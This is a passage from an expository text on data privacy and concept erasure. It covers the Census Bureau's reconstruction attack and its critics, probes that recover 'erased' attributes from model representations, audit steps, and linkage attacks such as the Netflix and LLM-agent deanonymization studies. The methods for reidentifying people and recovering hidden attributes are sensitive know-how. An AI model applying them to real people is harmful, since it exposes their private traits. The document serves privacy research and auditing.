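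For each block, the tables give ages in 38 bands, single years up to 21 and wider bands after that. Two of the tables together fix the exact number of men and women in each band, so the only uncertainty is which race and ethnicity belong to which person. Abowd and colleagues calculated the largest share of a block's records that could differ between two solutions that fit the tables. That share was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Nationally, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the swapped file. The calculation uses only public tables, so an outsider can tell which blocks they have rebuilt exactly.

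More tables make the solution more certain. Using 32 of the 34 tables exactly solved the blocks of 83 million people, and the last two tables added another 14 million.

The Bureau also compared the rebuilt records with the census responses as they were before swapping. It found that 91.9% of the records matched when ages were grouped into bands, but only 46.6% did when exact ages had to match.

### Putting names to the records

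The rebuilt records had no names, so the attackers next matched them to outside data. Between 2009 and 2011, the Bureau had bought files from four commercial providers that listed people's names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth. For each person in these files, the attackers looked for a rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age, and attached its race and ethnicity to that person. They then checked the results against the confidential responses, which is possible only inside the Bureau.

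Only 37% of the records in the commercial files matched the census on person, block, sex and age band. To model a better-informed attacker, the Census Bureau repeated the join using identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself.

| Attacker's outside data | People linked to a rebuilt record | Race and ethnicity correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial files | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% |
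| The census's own identities and ages | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% |

The second row is more plausible than it looks. Ted points out in *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack* that an attacker needs accurate data only about the people they are targeting, and that an employer has such data about its staff.

Much of the criticism responded to earlier figures. Ted reports that in the Bureau's first accounts, the commercial files produced 138 million links, 52 million of them correct. The blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that the best possible outside data produced 238 million links, of which about 180 million were correct, or 58% of the population. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

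### Do the tables fit only one set of records?

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the Bureau had picked one solution out of a practically infinite number. In one census tract (a group of neighboring blocks) in Laramie County, Wyoming, there were 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29, living in nine different blocks. Tables for the whole tract give their exact ages: one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. Nothing says which man lived in which block. The number of ways to assign the ages is

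13 × 792 × 10 × 3 × 1 = 308,880

and every one of them fits the tables.

Muralidhar then built ten different solutions for all 338 men in that age group in the tract, and joined each one to an outside file, which he had to simulate because the Bureau's is confidential. No rebuilt record got the same name in nine or more of the ten solutions. On average, any two solutions gave the same name to only 16% of the records. He argued that if an attacker published one set of names, someone could immediately refute it with another.

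Muralidhar's arithmetic is right, but all of the ambiguity is in the exact age within a band. Abowd and colleagues can link records by age band instead, and for bands the solution is often unique. In 26 of Muralidhar's blocks, only one man was aged 25 to 29. Muralidhar's join sometimes failed in those blocks because the solution had assigned the man a slightly wrong age. An attacker who matches on block, sex and age band finds the man every time, and learns his race from the block's tables.

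Muralidhar's objection is stronger where several people share an age band. One block in the tract had ten men aged 25 to 29 with four combinations of race and ethnicity among them, and you can't tell from the tables alone which man had which combination. Nationally, 44% of people were the only person of their sex and age in their block. The attack identifies many of those people, but the objection applies to many of the others.

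### Is the attack better than guessing?

A second group of critics accepted the match rates but denied that they were meaningful. Most people have the same race and ethnicity as most of their neighbors, so a guess based on the neighbors will often be right. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) describes a simulation by the demographers Ruggles and Van Riper. They filled 10,000 imaginary blocks at random from national statistics, used a fresh random draw as the reconstruction, and assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time. On average, 41% of the records matched, compared with about 45% for the Bureau's attack.

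Francis guessed that everyone belonged to the largest racial and ethnic group in their block. The guess was right 75% of the time on average and covered 98% of the population. The Bureau's attack, using the best outside data, was equally accurate but covered only 85%. Francis's guess required only an address, and it also worked on a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new method for 2020. He argued that a comparable success rate can't be evidence of a privacy breach, because the Bureau publishes its tables so that people can draw this kind of conclusion. He added that accurate reconstruction alone proves little. For example, if a table has thousands of rows but its only column is sex, two totals are enough to rebuild it perfectly without harming anyone's privacy.

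The Bureau's reply uses a different definition of a breach, under which an inference violates someone's confidentiality if it would have been impossible without that person's own response. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. If the Asian resident had not responded, the tables would show nine White people, and every sensible guess about her race would be wrong. A correct inference about her can therefore come only from her own answer. A correct guess about any of the White residents would have been just as easy without that resident's response.

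Abowd and colleagues therefore singled out people in exactly solved blocks who were outside their block's largest group and shared their sex and age band with no one else there. The table gives the share of links with correctly inferred race and ethnicity.

| Method | Everyone, commercial files | Everyone, accurate outside data | Singled-out group, commercial files | Singled-out group, accurate outside data |
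|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's largest group | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's groups | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| The confidential swapped file | 48.5% | 85.3% | 96.4% | 95.6% |

The critics were right about the average, since with the commercial files, guessing the largest group is more accurate than the attack. But that guess fails almost completely for people who stand out from their neighbors, while the rebuilt records expose them about as well as the confidential file would. Anyone auditing an eraser can also be misled by an average, because a probe whose accuracy over all inputs is close to the baseline may still recover the concept almost perfectly for a minority of them.

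According to the paper's abstract, an attacker can infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy, but 3.4 million is the size of the whole group. Even with accurate outside data, the attack linked only 2.4 million of them to a record, and it was correct for 2.3 million. The swapped file allows no more links than that, so swapping apparently hid the rest. The Bureau also used confidential responses to decide who belonged to the group. An outsider sees only a rebuilt record that differs from its neighbors, and can't tell whether swapping moved it there from another block.

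Francis suspected that the Bureau's attack would do about as well on data protected by the new method. When the Bureau later tried this, accuracy for the singled-out group fell from 95% to 22%, about what proportional guessing achieves. Swapping half of all households still left accuracy at 76% to 78%.

### Ranking the rebuilt records

An attacker can also look for evidence that a particular record is right when the reconstruction as a whole is uncertain. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the same data many times from different random starting points. They ranked each record by how often it appeared, since a record that keeps recurring is probably real. The true 2010 records are secret, so they tested the method on synthetic records that the Bureau had released. One experiment used one tract from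 each state and ignored which block people lived in. They took the highest-ranked records, half as many as there were distinct records in the test data, and more than 90% of them matched a record in that data.

To test whether the attack did better than guessing, Dick and colleagues compared their rankings with guesses based on national, state, county and more local populations. Starting from random data, the attack beat every guess except the most local one, which was unusually strong because it came from a randomly chosen half of the data under attack. When the attack started from the same information, it beat that guess too. The tables must therefore have revealed something about these particular records beyond the makeup of the local population.

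Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, reran the experiments with the original code and counted how many people shared each record. The most common records ranked highest, with correlations between rank and frequency of 0.71 to 0.99. In some cases hundreds of people had the same record, so finding it identifies none of them. People with rare records are easier to identify, but their records almost never ranked near the top. The method also produced between four and 48 times as many nonexistent kinds of record as there were real ones.

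In a published response that Sánchez and colleagues quote, Dick and colleagues answered that being one of several similar people does not always protect someone's privacy. If two 46-year-old married men of the same race and education have identical records, an attacker who finds the record learns the income and citizenship of both without having to tell them apart. Sánchez and colleagues replied that this works only if nobody else with the same visible characteristics has a different income or citizenship, and if the reconstruction doesn't also produce false records that match the two men. They considered that unlikely, given how many false records the reconstruction produced.

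Their argument about identification is stronger, since a high rank mostly indicates that a record is common. But their result does not apply to the Bureau's attack, which does not rank records. When only one set of records fits a block's published statistics, the rare records in it are as certain as the common ones.

### What the attack has not shown

Some critics point to the lack of known victims. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says that there is "not a single documented case" of an outsider using census data to reveal a particular person's answers. This means the harm is so far hypothetical, but it is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attacker would have little reason to announce the attack and the people affected would have no way of noticing. In March 2024, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues answered letters from three groups of critics in *Reply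 to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al* and credited outside feedback with improving the new system.

Francis also asked the Bureau for an example in which the attack reveals much more than the statistics are meant to reveal. The Bureau has answered only in part, by demonstrating this for the race and ethnicity of people who differ from their neighbors. Abowd and colleagues say that the other 2010 tables would let an attacker infer more sensitive facts, such as whether someone was in a same-sex marriage or whether a child was adopted. These facts are much harder to guess from a person's neighbors, so a successful attack on them would be far more revealing. But Abowd and colleagues did not try to rebuild households, and their results do not show how often such an attack would succeed.

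## Checking whether the concept can be rebuilt from what the eraser left

Someone who receives an erased representation is in a similar position to someone reading census tables. The eraser has removed the direction that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, but the recipient still has hundreds of accurate numbers about the same text or photograph.

| Published statistics | Erased representation |
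|---|---|
| Each person's secret bit | The concept Z of each input |
| The records that the office withholds | The direction that the eraser deletes |
| Accurate published answers | The numbers that survive in X′ |
| Known equations that link answers to secrets | A relation that the reader has to learn from labelled examples |

The analogy to database reconstruction holds well for the numbers that survive erasure, because there are many of them and much of their content overlaps. LEACE erases gender from BERT's representations by deleting one dimension out of 768, and it adds no noise to the rest. Parts of speech were still partly readable even after INLP had deleted 360 dimensions.

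A small example shows how the survivors can give a concept away. Let s be 1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = 0, with both values equally likely. Let a be the result of a fair coin toss, also 1 or −1, that has nothing to do with Z. Suppose the model computes

X = (s, a, a·s)

These three numbers are uncorrelated and only the first covaries with Z, so LEACE sets the first to its average and leaves the others alone: X′ = (0, a, a·s). Each remaining number is equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever Z is, but their product is a·a·s = s. As with the hospital's two totals, the secret can be recovered only by combining the two numbers.

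The analogy fails if the model computes only X = (s, a). The erased version is then (0, a), and no method can recover any information about Z from it, because a is a coin toss independent of Z. More generally, a concept cannot be rebuilt if it was stored only in the deleted direction and is independent of everything else in X.

Dinur and Nissim could prove that their attacks work on any database because every answer is a count of the secrets themselves, and an accurate count has to depend on what it counts. The numbers left in X′ don't have to depend on Z, so there is no general theorem that an erased concept can always be recovered. Whether it can be recovered has to be tested for each model and dataset.

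The difference in the last row of the table also makes the attacker's job harder. An attacker on the census knows exactly how each count depends on the records, whereas how a neural network's numbers depend on gender isn't known in advance. A reader of X′ therefore usually needs some inputs whose Z is already known. Such inputs are often easy to get. For example, a hospital that receives erased X-ray representations from a shared project could take the labels from its own patients' records.

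### Processing can make a hidden concept readable

Information theory has a rule that seems to limit what a recipient can do with X′. The *data-processing inequality* states that for any function f,

I(f(X′); Z) ≤ I(X′; Z)

so no calculation on X′ can add information about Z. The reason is simple. A reader of unlimited power who holds X′ could compute f(X′) itself, so it can't be better off with f(X′) alone. If X′ is independent of Z, it therefore stays independent after any amount of processing, which is what makes perfect erasure so valuable.

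The same argument doesn't work for a restricted reader, because f may be a calculation that the reader can't do. A linear reader gets no information about Z from (0, a, a·s), but if the last two numbers are first multiplied, it predicts Z correctly every time. The multiplication leaves the mutual information at one bit but raises the information available to a linear reader from zero to one bit.

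A proof about predicting Z linearly from X′ doesn't automatically cover predicting Z linearly from something computed from X′. That includes the output of any later network layer and of any classifier the recipient trains, even a linear one.

### Reading the concept from a classifier's predictions

Suppose a company erases gender from its representations of biographies, trains a linear classifier on them to predict the permitted task W, and passes on only the predicted labels. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that these labels can still reveal gender. Earlier work had assumed they would not, since a linear classifier has no access to the erased information. That assumption holds approximately for two labels, under certain conditions, but can fail completely for more than two.

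Their readers are *log-linear models*, which compute weighted sums and convert them into probabilities. Logistic regression is the two-class version. X′ is *log-linearly guarded* to within ε if no log-linear model can extract ε or more bits about Z from it. This is linear guardedness for cross-entropy loss only, with a tolerance of ε.

For a concept with two values and a classifier with two labels, Ravfogel and colleagues prove two bounds. One measures the leak in bits. It applies to readers that compare a weighted sum with a threshold and then output one of only two probabilities, such as 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other. If no reader of this kind can extract ε bits about Z from X′, then none can extract ε bits from the predicted labels. The proof shows that the labels offer no new way of reading:

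1. The classifier's label depends only on whether a weighted sum of X′ is above a threshold.
2. A reader who sees only the label can follow it, reverse it or ignore it.
3. In each case, the result is a reader of X′ that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so the assumption already covers it.

The proof also assumes that no representation lies exactly on the classifier's threshold.

A bound in bits says little about accuracy. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 50.1% every time has a cross-entropy almost as high as a coin toss, yet it is always right. The other theorem therefore works with accuracy directly. It assumes that the two values of Z are equally common overall, and that no linear reader of X′ can guess Z with an accuracy of ½ + ε or more. Take a classifier that predicts "surgeon" for a share m of the men and a share f of the women. Anyone can turn it into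 a gender guesser by guessing "man" whenever it predicts "surgeon". The accuracy of this guess is

½m + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(m − f)

The guess's accuracy is assumed to be below ½ + ε, so m − f, the difference between the shares of men and women who receive a given label, is less than 2ε. Reversing the guess gives the same limit on f − m. Ravfogel and colleagues add up the differences for both labels to get their bound of 4ε. If the best linear reader is right 52% of the time, the two shares can differ by at most four percentage points. The bound holds even if nearly all the surgeons in the data are men, because it depends only on the overall balance of men and women.

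Both theorems assume more than LEACE provides. In the earlier example of a single number (−1 or 1 when Z = 0, −3 or 3 when Z = 1), X′ linearly guards Z, but the rule "x above 2" is right 75% of the time, so ε is 0.25. A two-class classifier using this threshold would give one of its labels to half of the inputs with Z = 1 and to none with Z = 0. Each label's frequency therefore differs by 0.5 between the two groups. These differences add up to 1, which equals the limit of 4ε, and the labels carry about 0.31 bits about Z. To use either bound, an auditor has to measure how well thresholded readers do, because equal class means don't determine this.

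In practice, two-label classifiers leaked little about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of the web biographies, then trained classifiers to tell apart 15 random pairs of professions. On new biographies, the predicted professions revealed far less about gender than the unedited representations did. When they instead trained a two-label classifier specifically to leak gender, it leaked more, though still less than the unedited representations. They attributed this to RLACE's imperfect performance on new data.

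### Four labels are enough

With more than two labels, the classifier computes one weighted sum per label and picks the label with the largest sum. Each sum is linear, and so is the boundary between any two labels. But picking the largest of several sums is not linear, and that nonlinearity is enough to recover an erased concept.

The two surviving numbers from the example above, a and a·s, put each input in one of the four quadrants of the plane, and Z = 1 exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. Ravfogel and colleagues use this kind of arrangement with a four-label classifier whose weights point into the four quadrants.

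| Point | Z | Label 1, weights (1, 1) | Label 2, weights (−1, 1) | Label 3, weights (−1, −1) | Label 4, weights (1, −1) | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Every column of sums averages zero for both values of Z, so the sums still linearly guard the concept, but the predicted labels don't. Labels 1 and 3 always mean Z = 1, and labels 2 and 4 always mean Z = 0. A second linear model can therefore recover Z from the labels by giving labels 1 and 3 a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. Used in sequence, the two linear models recover a concept that neither could recover from X′ alone. Tripling all the weights in the table raises the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label from 78% to 99.5%.

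Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data that flat boundaries divide into regions where all points have the same value of Z. For such data, some classifier with one label per region leaks almost the entire bit, however well X′ guards Z against log-linear readers. They prove only that such a classifier exists, not that ordinary classifiers leak.

To test whether real representations are arranged this way, they returned to the biographies and trained classifiers with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 labels. They trained each classifier together with a second log-linear model that predicted gender from the classifier's output. The labels had no preset meaning, so training could use them in whatever way best helped predict gender. With only four to eight labels, the second model recovered almost all the information about gender.

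These labels were not professions, so the result doesn't establish how much a classifier trained on the 28 professions would leak. It is better evidence of what a nonlinear model can recover from X′. A log-linear model that takes another's output as input is a small neural network with one hidden unit per label. On this evidence, a network with four to eight hidden units can find gender in representations even after RLACE has removed nearly all the gender information a linear model could use.

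### Erasing for one reader does not stop another

One response is to erase the concept for nonlinear readers too. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tried this with kernels, which implicitly replace a representation with a longer list of features. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two turns two numbers into six features, including their squares and their product. A concept that is nonlinear in the original numbers may be linear in these features, in which case an eraser can delete its direction there.

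The experiment used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The goal was to remove information about whether a word is associated more with men or with women. For each kernel, a projection learned to delete one direction while a classifier learned to find gender in what was left. A small network then translated the result back into ordinary word representations. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy afterwards.

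| Kernel used for erasure | Reader with the same kernel and settings | Reader with the same kernel, other settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% | 97% |
| Equal mix of all five | 49% | 49% | 97% |

The erasers mostly blocked the readers they were designed to block, although a Laplace reader still scored 75% against the eraser designed for it. But the protection against polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace readers disappeared when the attacker changed the kernel's settings, and a network with one hidden layer recovered the concept despite every eraser.

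Such failures are possible because a different kernel, or the same kernel with other settings, builds different features. Suppose X′ is a single number x. When Z = 0, x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. When Z = 1, x is 0 half of the time and otherwise √2 or −√2 with equal probability. For both values of Z, the average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 1. By the same argument as for linear guardedness, no reader that takes a weighted sum of x and x² can have a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But (x² − 1)² is 0 when Z = 0 and 1 when Z = 1, so a reader that can also use x⁴ recovers the concept exactly. An eraser could equalise the average of x⁴ too, but the attacker could then use another feature.

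A small network could still predict gender with 97% accuracy after the erasure, although other tests made the erasure look more successful. A standard test of stereotyped associations, such as whether men's names are closer than women's to the names of scientific fields, gave a score of 1.56 before erasure and about 0.74 afterward with every kernel. The edits also did little damage, since the correlation between the representations' word similarities and human ratings stayed close to 0.40. These results might satisfy someone who wanted only to weaken stereotyped associations, but the erasure does not prevent a recipient from inferring gender.

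Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues concluded that exhaustively erasing a nonlinear concept was still an open problem. Newer nonlinear erasers do much better against neural networks. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's comparison on the biographies, they brought the accuracy of nonlinear gender probes down to between 54% and 59%, but also reduced accuracy in predicting profession from 80% to between 51% and 66%.

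### LEACE on photographs of faces

The most thorough test of LEACE against a nonlinear reader is an experiment that He and colleagues reported in November 2026. It used photographs from CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities. Each image is labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling, wearing glasses or having black hair, which stand in here for sensitive ones.

He and colleagues explored the data on a fifth of the people and fixed their hypotheses before looking at the rest, which comprised 161,840 images of 8,142 people. They had chosen 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as the permitted task W and the other as the concept Z. Of these pairs, 85 had enough images of every combination to analyse. The representations came from four widely used image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder MAE), and each was a list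 of 768 numbers.

The experimenters fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained the attackers on the erased representations of a second, and tested them on a third, with no overlap between the groups. They rotated the groups so that everyone's photographs served as test data once. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person, so if the same person appeared in both training and testing, an attacker could learn to recognise the face and use the attribute memorised in training.

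The two attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. Both were trained on images with known Z, roughly 23,000 per run, and had no access to the eraser. He and colleagues also ran an audit that an eraser's owner might run, training and scoring a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE. The table gives the AUROC for the concept, averaged over the 85 pairs, as a range across the four image models.

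| Reader of the erased representations | Scored on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The eraser's own fitting data | 0.5 |
| Linear attacker | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

All three rows describe the same erased representations. The first two are the linear results discussed earlier, and the first is 0.5 by construction. The third means that if you pick one photograph with the attribute and one without, the network scores the one with the attribute higher about nine times out of ten.

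To measure how much LEACE hindered the stronger attackers, He and colleagues compared the attackers' scores before and after erasure. For this comparison, they also gave the attacker the value of W and counted only pairs of photographs with the same W. After erasure, the attacker kept from 91.5% (for MAE) to 97.3% (for DINOv2) of its original advantage over chance. Its scores were then 0.860 to 0.900, which implies that they had been only about 0.01 to 0.03 higher before erasure.

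If anything, these figures understate the leak, because the network had one fixed design and the experimenters did little to tune it beyond stopping the training at the right moment. The attack also needed little compute. Fitting the eraser and then training and testing all the probes and attackers took an average of 50 seconds per run on one high-end graphics processor. The same kind of network also did well on erased hospital X-rays, where the concept was a sensitive one.

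The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that a concept is unrecoverable just because linear readers can't recover it. For these models and attributes, the second of the six attackers, a recipient who can use any reader, recovers the concept almost as well after erasure as before.

### Running an audit

Testing X′ against a recipient of this kind takes little more work than a linear audit. A reasonable protocol has five steps.

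1. Use separate data to fit the eraser, train the readers and score them. Where one person or source contributes several inputs, keep them all in the same part.

2. Train readers from several families and report the highest score. Simai and colleagues searched for the strongest neural network to test their nonlinear eraser, then added a second network, a Gaussian-kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the labels of the most similar known examples. Of the three additions, the nearest-neighbour rule found the most gender information in the biographies, with an accuracy of 56.8% against 53.7% for always guessing the majority. On one set of tweets it did worse than the majority guess, with 62.4% against 63.1%, while the second network reached 64.1%. An auditor can't know in advance which family will find the most.

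3. Run the same readers on the unedited X. If a reader fails there too, its failure on X′ means nothing. The starting point also gives a cut-off its meaning. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* counts an erasure as strong if linear leakage is below 10%, on a scale from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect prediction. Leakage before erasure was 98% for gender in biographies of surgeons and nurses, but only 42% for mentions of gender or sexual orientation in online comments, so the same cut-off requires a much larger reduction in the first case.

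4. Find out what chance alone produces by training the readers on shuffled labels. When He and colleagues did this, 97.5% of the scores on the photographs were below about 0.523. On the X-rays, where some combinations of labels were rare, the corresponding figure was 0.578. A score of 0.55 would therefore be evidence of a leak in one dataset and consistent with noise in the other.

5. Measure how hard the concept is to learn as well as how accurately a reader ends up predicting it. Saillenfest and Lemberger report the *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write down all the labels for someone who already has the representations. For gender in the biographies, it was about 3,000 bits before erasure. The eraser with the lowest probe accuracy, 54.1%, raised it to 194,000 bits, but another with a probe accuracy of 58.8% raised it to 237,000. The two measures can thus rank erasers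 differently. It is also worth plotting each reader's score against the number of labelled examples. If the score is still rising at the end, an attacker with more labels will do better than the auditor did.

The third step is necessary but not sufficient, because an edit can stop one kind of classifier from predicting a concept without removing the information about it. In the kernel experiment, classifiers with a sigmoid kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy before erasure and 49% after it, whichever kernel the eraser had used. An auditor who relied on them would have passed every eraser in the table, including those after which a small network still predicted gender with 97% accuracy.

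A successful probe and a failed one therefore don't carry equal weight. If L is a probe's average cross-entropy on new data, measured in bits, then

I(X′; Z) ≥ H(Z) − L

because no probe can have a lower average cross-entropy than the uncertainty that really remains. Suppose Z is as unpredictable as a fair coin. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits proves, up to sampling error, that X′ reveals at least 0.4 bits about it. A probe that does no better than a coin toss has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and proves only that X′ reveals at least zero bits, which was certain before anyone trained it. More probes can raise this lower limit, but no number of failed ones sets an upper limit on what X′ reveals.

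## Checking whether outside information brings the concept back

Most of the readers considered so far had only X′ and some labelled examples. Real recipients usually also have *side information*, which is whatever they know from other sources. A *linkage attack* joins that information to the release, as the census attackers did when they matched the rebuilt records to commercial files.

### Removing names, and then k-anonymity

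In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees shared medical data on about 135,000 employees and relatives. It believed that the data were anonymous because they contained no names. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Both sources gave people's ZIP codes, birth dates and sexes, but the voter list also gave their names. Six voters had the same birth date as the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, so his medical records could be picked out. (A voter list omits unregistered residents, so a match like this is very likely but not certain.)

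Birth date, sex and ZIP code identify people because they have so many possible combinations. In Cambridge, five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates made 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census summaries that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 63% using the 2000 census.

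Sweeney's remedy was *k-anonymity*. The data holder lists the attributes that outsiders could look up elsewhere, then makes them less precise until every combination in the table belongs to at least k records. An exact age might become "30 to 39". Someone who joins the table to a voter list then finds at least k candidates for each person.

*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, gives two ways around this, using an invented hospital table with k = 4. Alice knows that her neighbour Bob is in the table, and his age and ZIP code narrow him down to four records. All four list cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Her friend Umeko also matches four records, two listing heart disease and two a viral infection. Alice knows that Umeko is Japanese and that heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so she concludes that Umeko has the infection.

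Groups whose members all share one diagnosis can be common even when nothing in the table is correlated. If a table of 60,000 records is divided into groups of five, and there are three equally likely diagnoses, about one group in 81 will have only one diagnosis. That reveals the diagnoses of around 740 people.

Both protections depended on a guess about what the attacker knew. Removing names works against someone who can only search by name, and k-anonymity works against someone who knows only the listed attributes. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the data holder can identify those attributes, but concedes that the holder "cannot always know what each recipient of the data knows".

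### Netflix, and what a linkage attack costs now

For some data, nobody could write such a list. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Any film a subscriber had mentioned to a colleague could help identify them. Blurring the ratings until several subscribers looked the same would have destroyed most of the data, because hardly any two subscribers had rated similar sets of films.

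Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, scored every published record by how well it fitted a few film ratings the attacker already knew, giving obscure films more weight than popular ones. The attack declared a match only if the best score exceeded the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. This let it tolerate errors and usually detect when the person was not in the data.

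With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, the attack could single out 99% of the records. With only two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it could single out 68%. Without dates, it could single out 84% if the attacker knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most rated.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. Two of these users each matched a Netflix record, one by 28 standard deviations over the next-best candidate and the other by 15. They had no independent confirmation of the matches, but margins this large are very unlikely to arise by chance. One user's private Netflix ratings included strong opinions on political and religious films that the user's IMDb ratings did not reveal.

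The Netflix attack needed data in neat columns, but language models can work from ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and stripped the identifying details from summaries of their posts. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per person. The success rate would be lower for most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Even so, someone who erases a concept can no longer assume that recipients won't bother to look for outside information.

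### One bit can restore an erased concept

In these attacks, the published record contained the secret, and side information showed whose it was. With an erased representation, side information can even restore a concept that X′ alone doesn't reveal at all.

The simplest example comes from He and colleagues. Let W and Z be two independent fair coin tosses, and let X′ be their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

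| W | Z | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Whether X′ is 0 or 1, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so X′ and Z are independent and their mutual information is zero. This meets the strictest definition of erasure discussed so far. But anyone who also knows W can read Z from the table. Cryptographers encrypt messages this way, with W as the key.

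This is similar to the earlier example with the surviving numbers a and a·s, except that both parts were in X′ there, while here one part is in X′ and the recipient has the other. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what a recipient can compute from X′ without adding new facts.

The total information available to someone who holds both X′ and W splits into two parts:

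I(X′, W; Z) = I(W; Z) + I(X′; Z | W)

The first term is *imputation*, the information W gives about Z without any representation. The second is *conditional leakage*, the information X′ adds about Z for someone who knows W. In the exclusive-or example, imputation is zero bits and conditional leakage is one bit. An eraser can reduce only conditional leakage, because it edits X and doesn't change the relationship between W and Z.

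### Imputation is not the eraser's fault

An attack can look impressive even when it only imputes the answer. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) reexamined published attacks that used a trained model to infer a sensitive attribute of people in its training data. They found that someone without the model could do about as well by predicting the attribute from the other facts the attacks took as given.

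How well imputation works depends on what the attacker knows about the population. Jayaraman and Evans tested attacks that tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records, and checked the 100 patients each attack ranked highest. When the attacker had 5,000 other records to learn from, imputation was right for 62% of those patients, compared with 64% for an attack that inspected the model's neurons. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, while the attack on the model still reached 50%. A fair baseline therefore has to give imputation the same outside knowledge the attacker has.

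Like the Census Bureau, Dwork and colleagues do not count an inference as a breach of privacy if it would have been possible without the person's own data. Their example is an inference about a smoker's health from a study finding that smoking causes cancer. The corresponding argument for erasure is that whoever permits W also permits what follows from W. The person concerned may still object to the inference, but the only way to prevent it is to withhold W.

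He and colleagues' main experiment involves a lot of imputation. It uses 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. In their scenario, hospitals share representations of the images so that recipients can diagnose pneumothorax (W), a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. The secret (Z) is whether the image shows a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. A tube shows that the patient has had invasive treatment, which the diagnosis alone does not.

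| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

Pneumothorax is present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The difference, written β, is about 0.77. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can rank patients with pneumothorax above the others, which predicts tubes with an AUROC of

½ + |β|/2 ≈ 0.886

This is the *imputation ceiling*, the highest AUROC that W alone allows. If X′ adds nothing to W, no reader of X′ can exceed this ceiling, so a higher score proves conditional leakage. Leakage can still be present when the score is no higher than the ceiling. In the exclusive-or example, the conditional leakage is total, yet a reader of X′ alone scores 0.5, which equals the ceiling.

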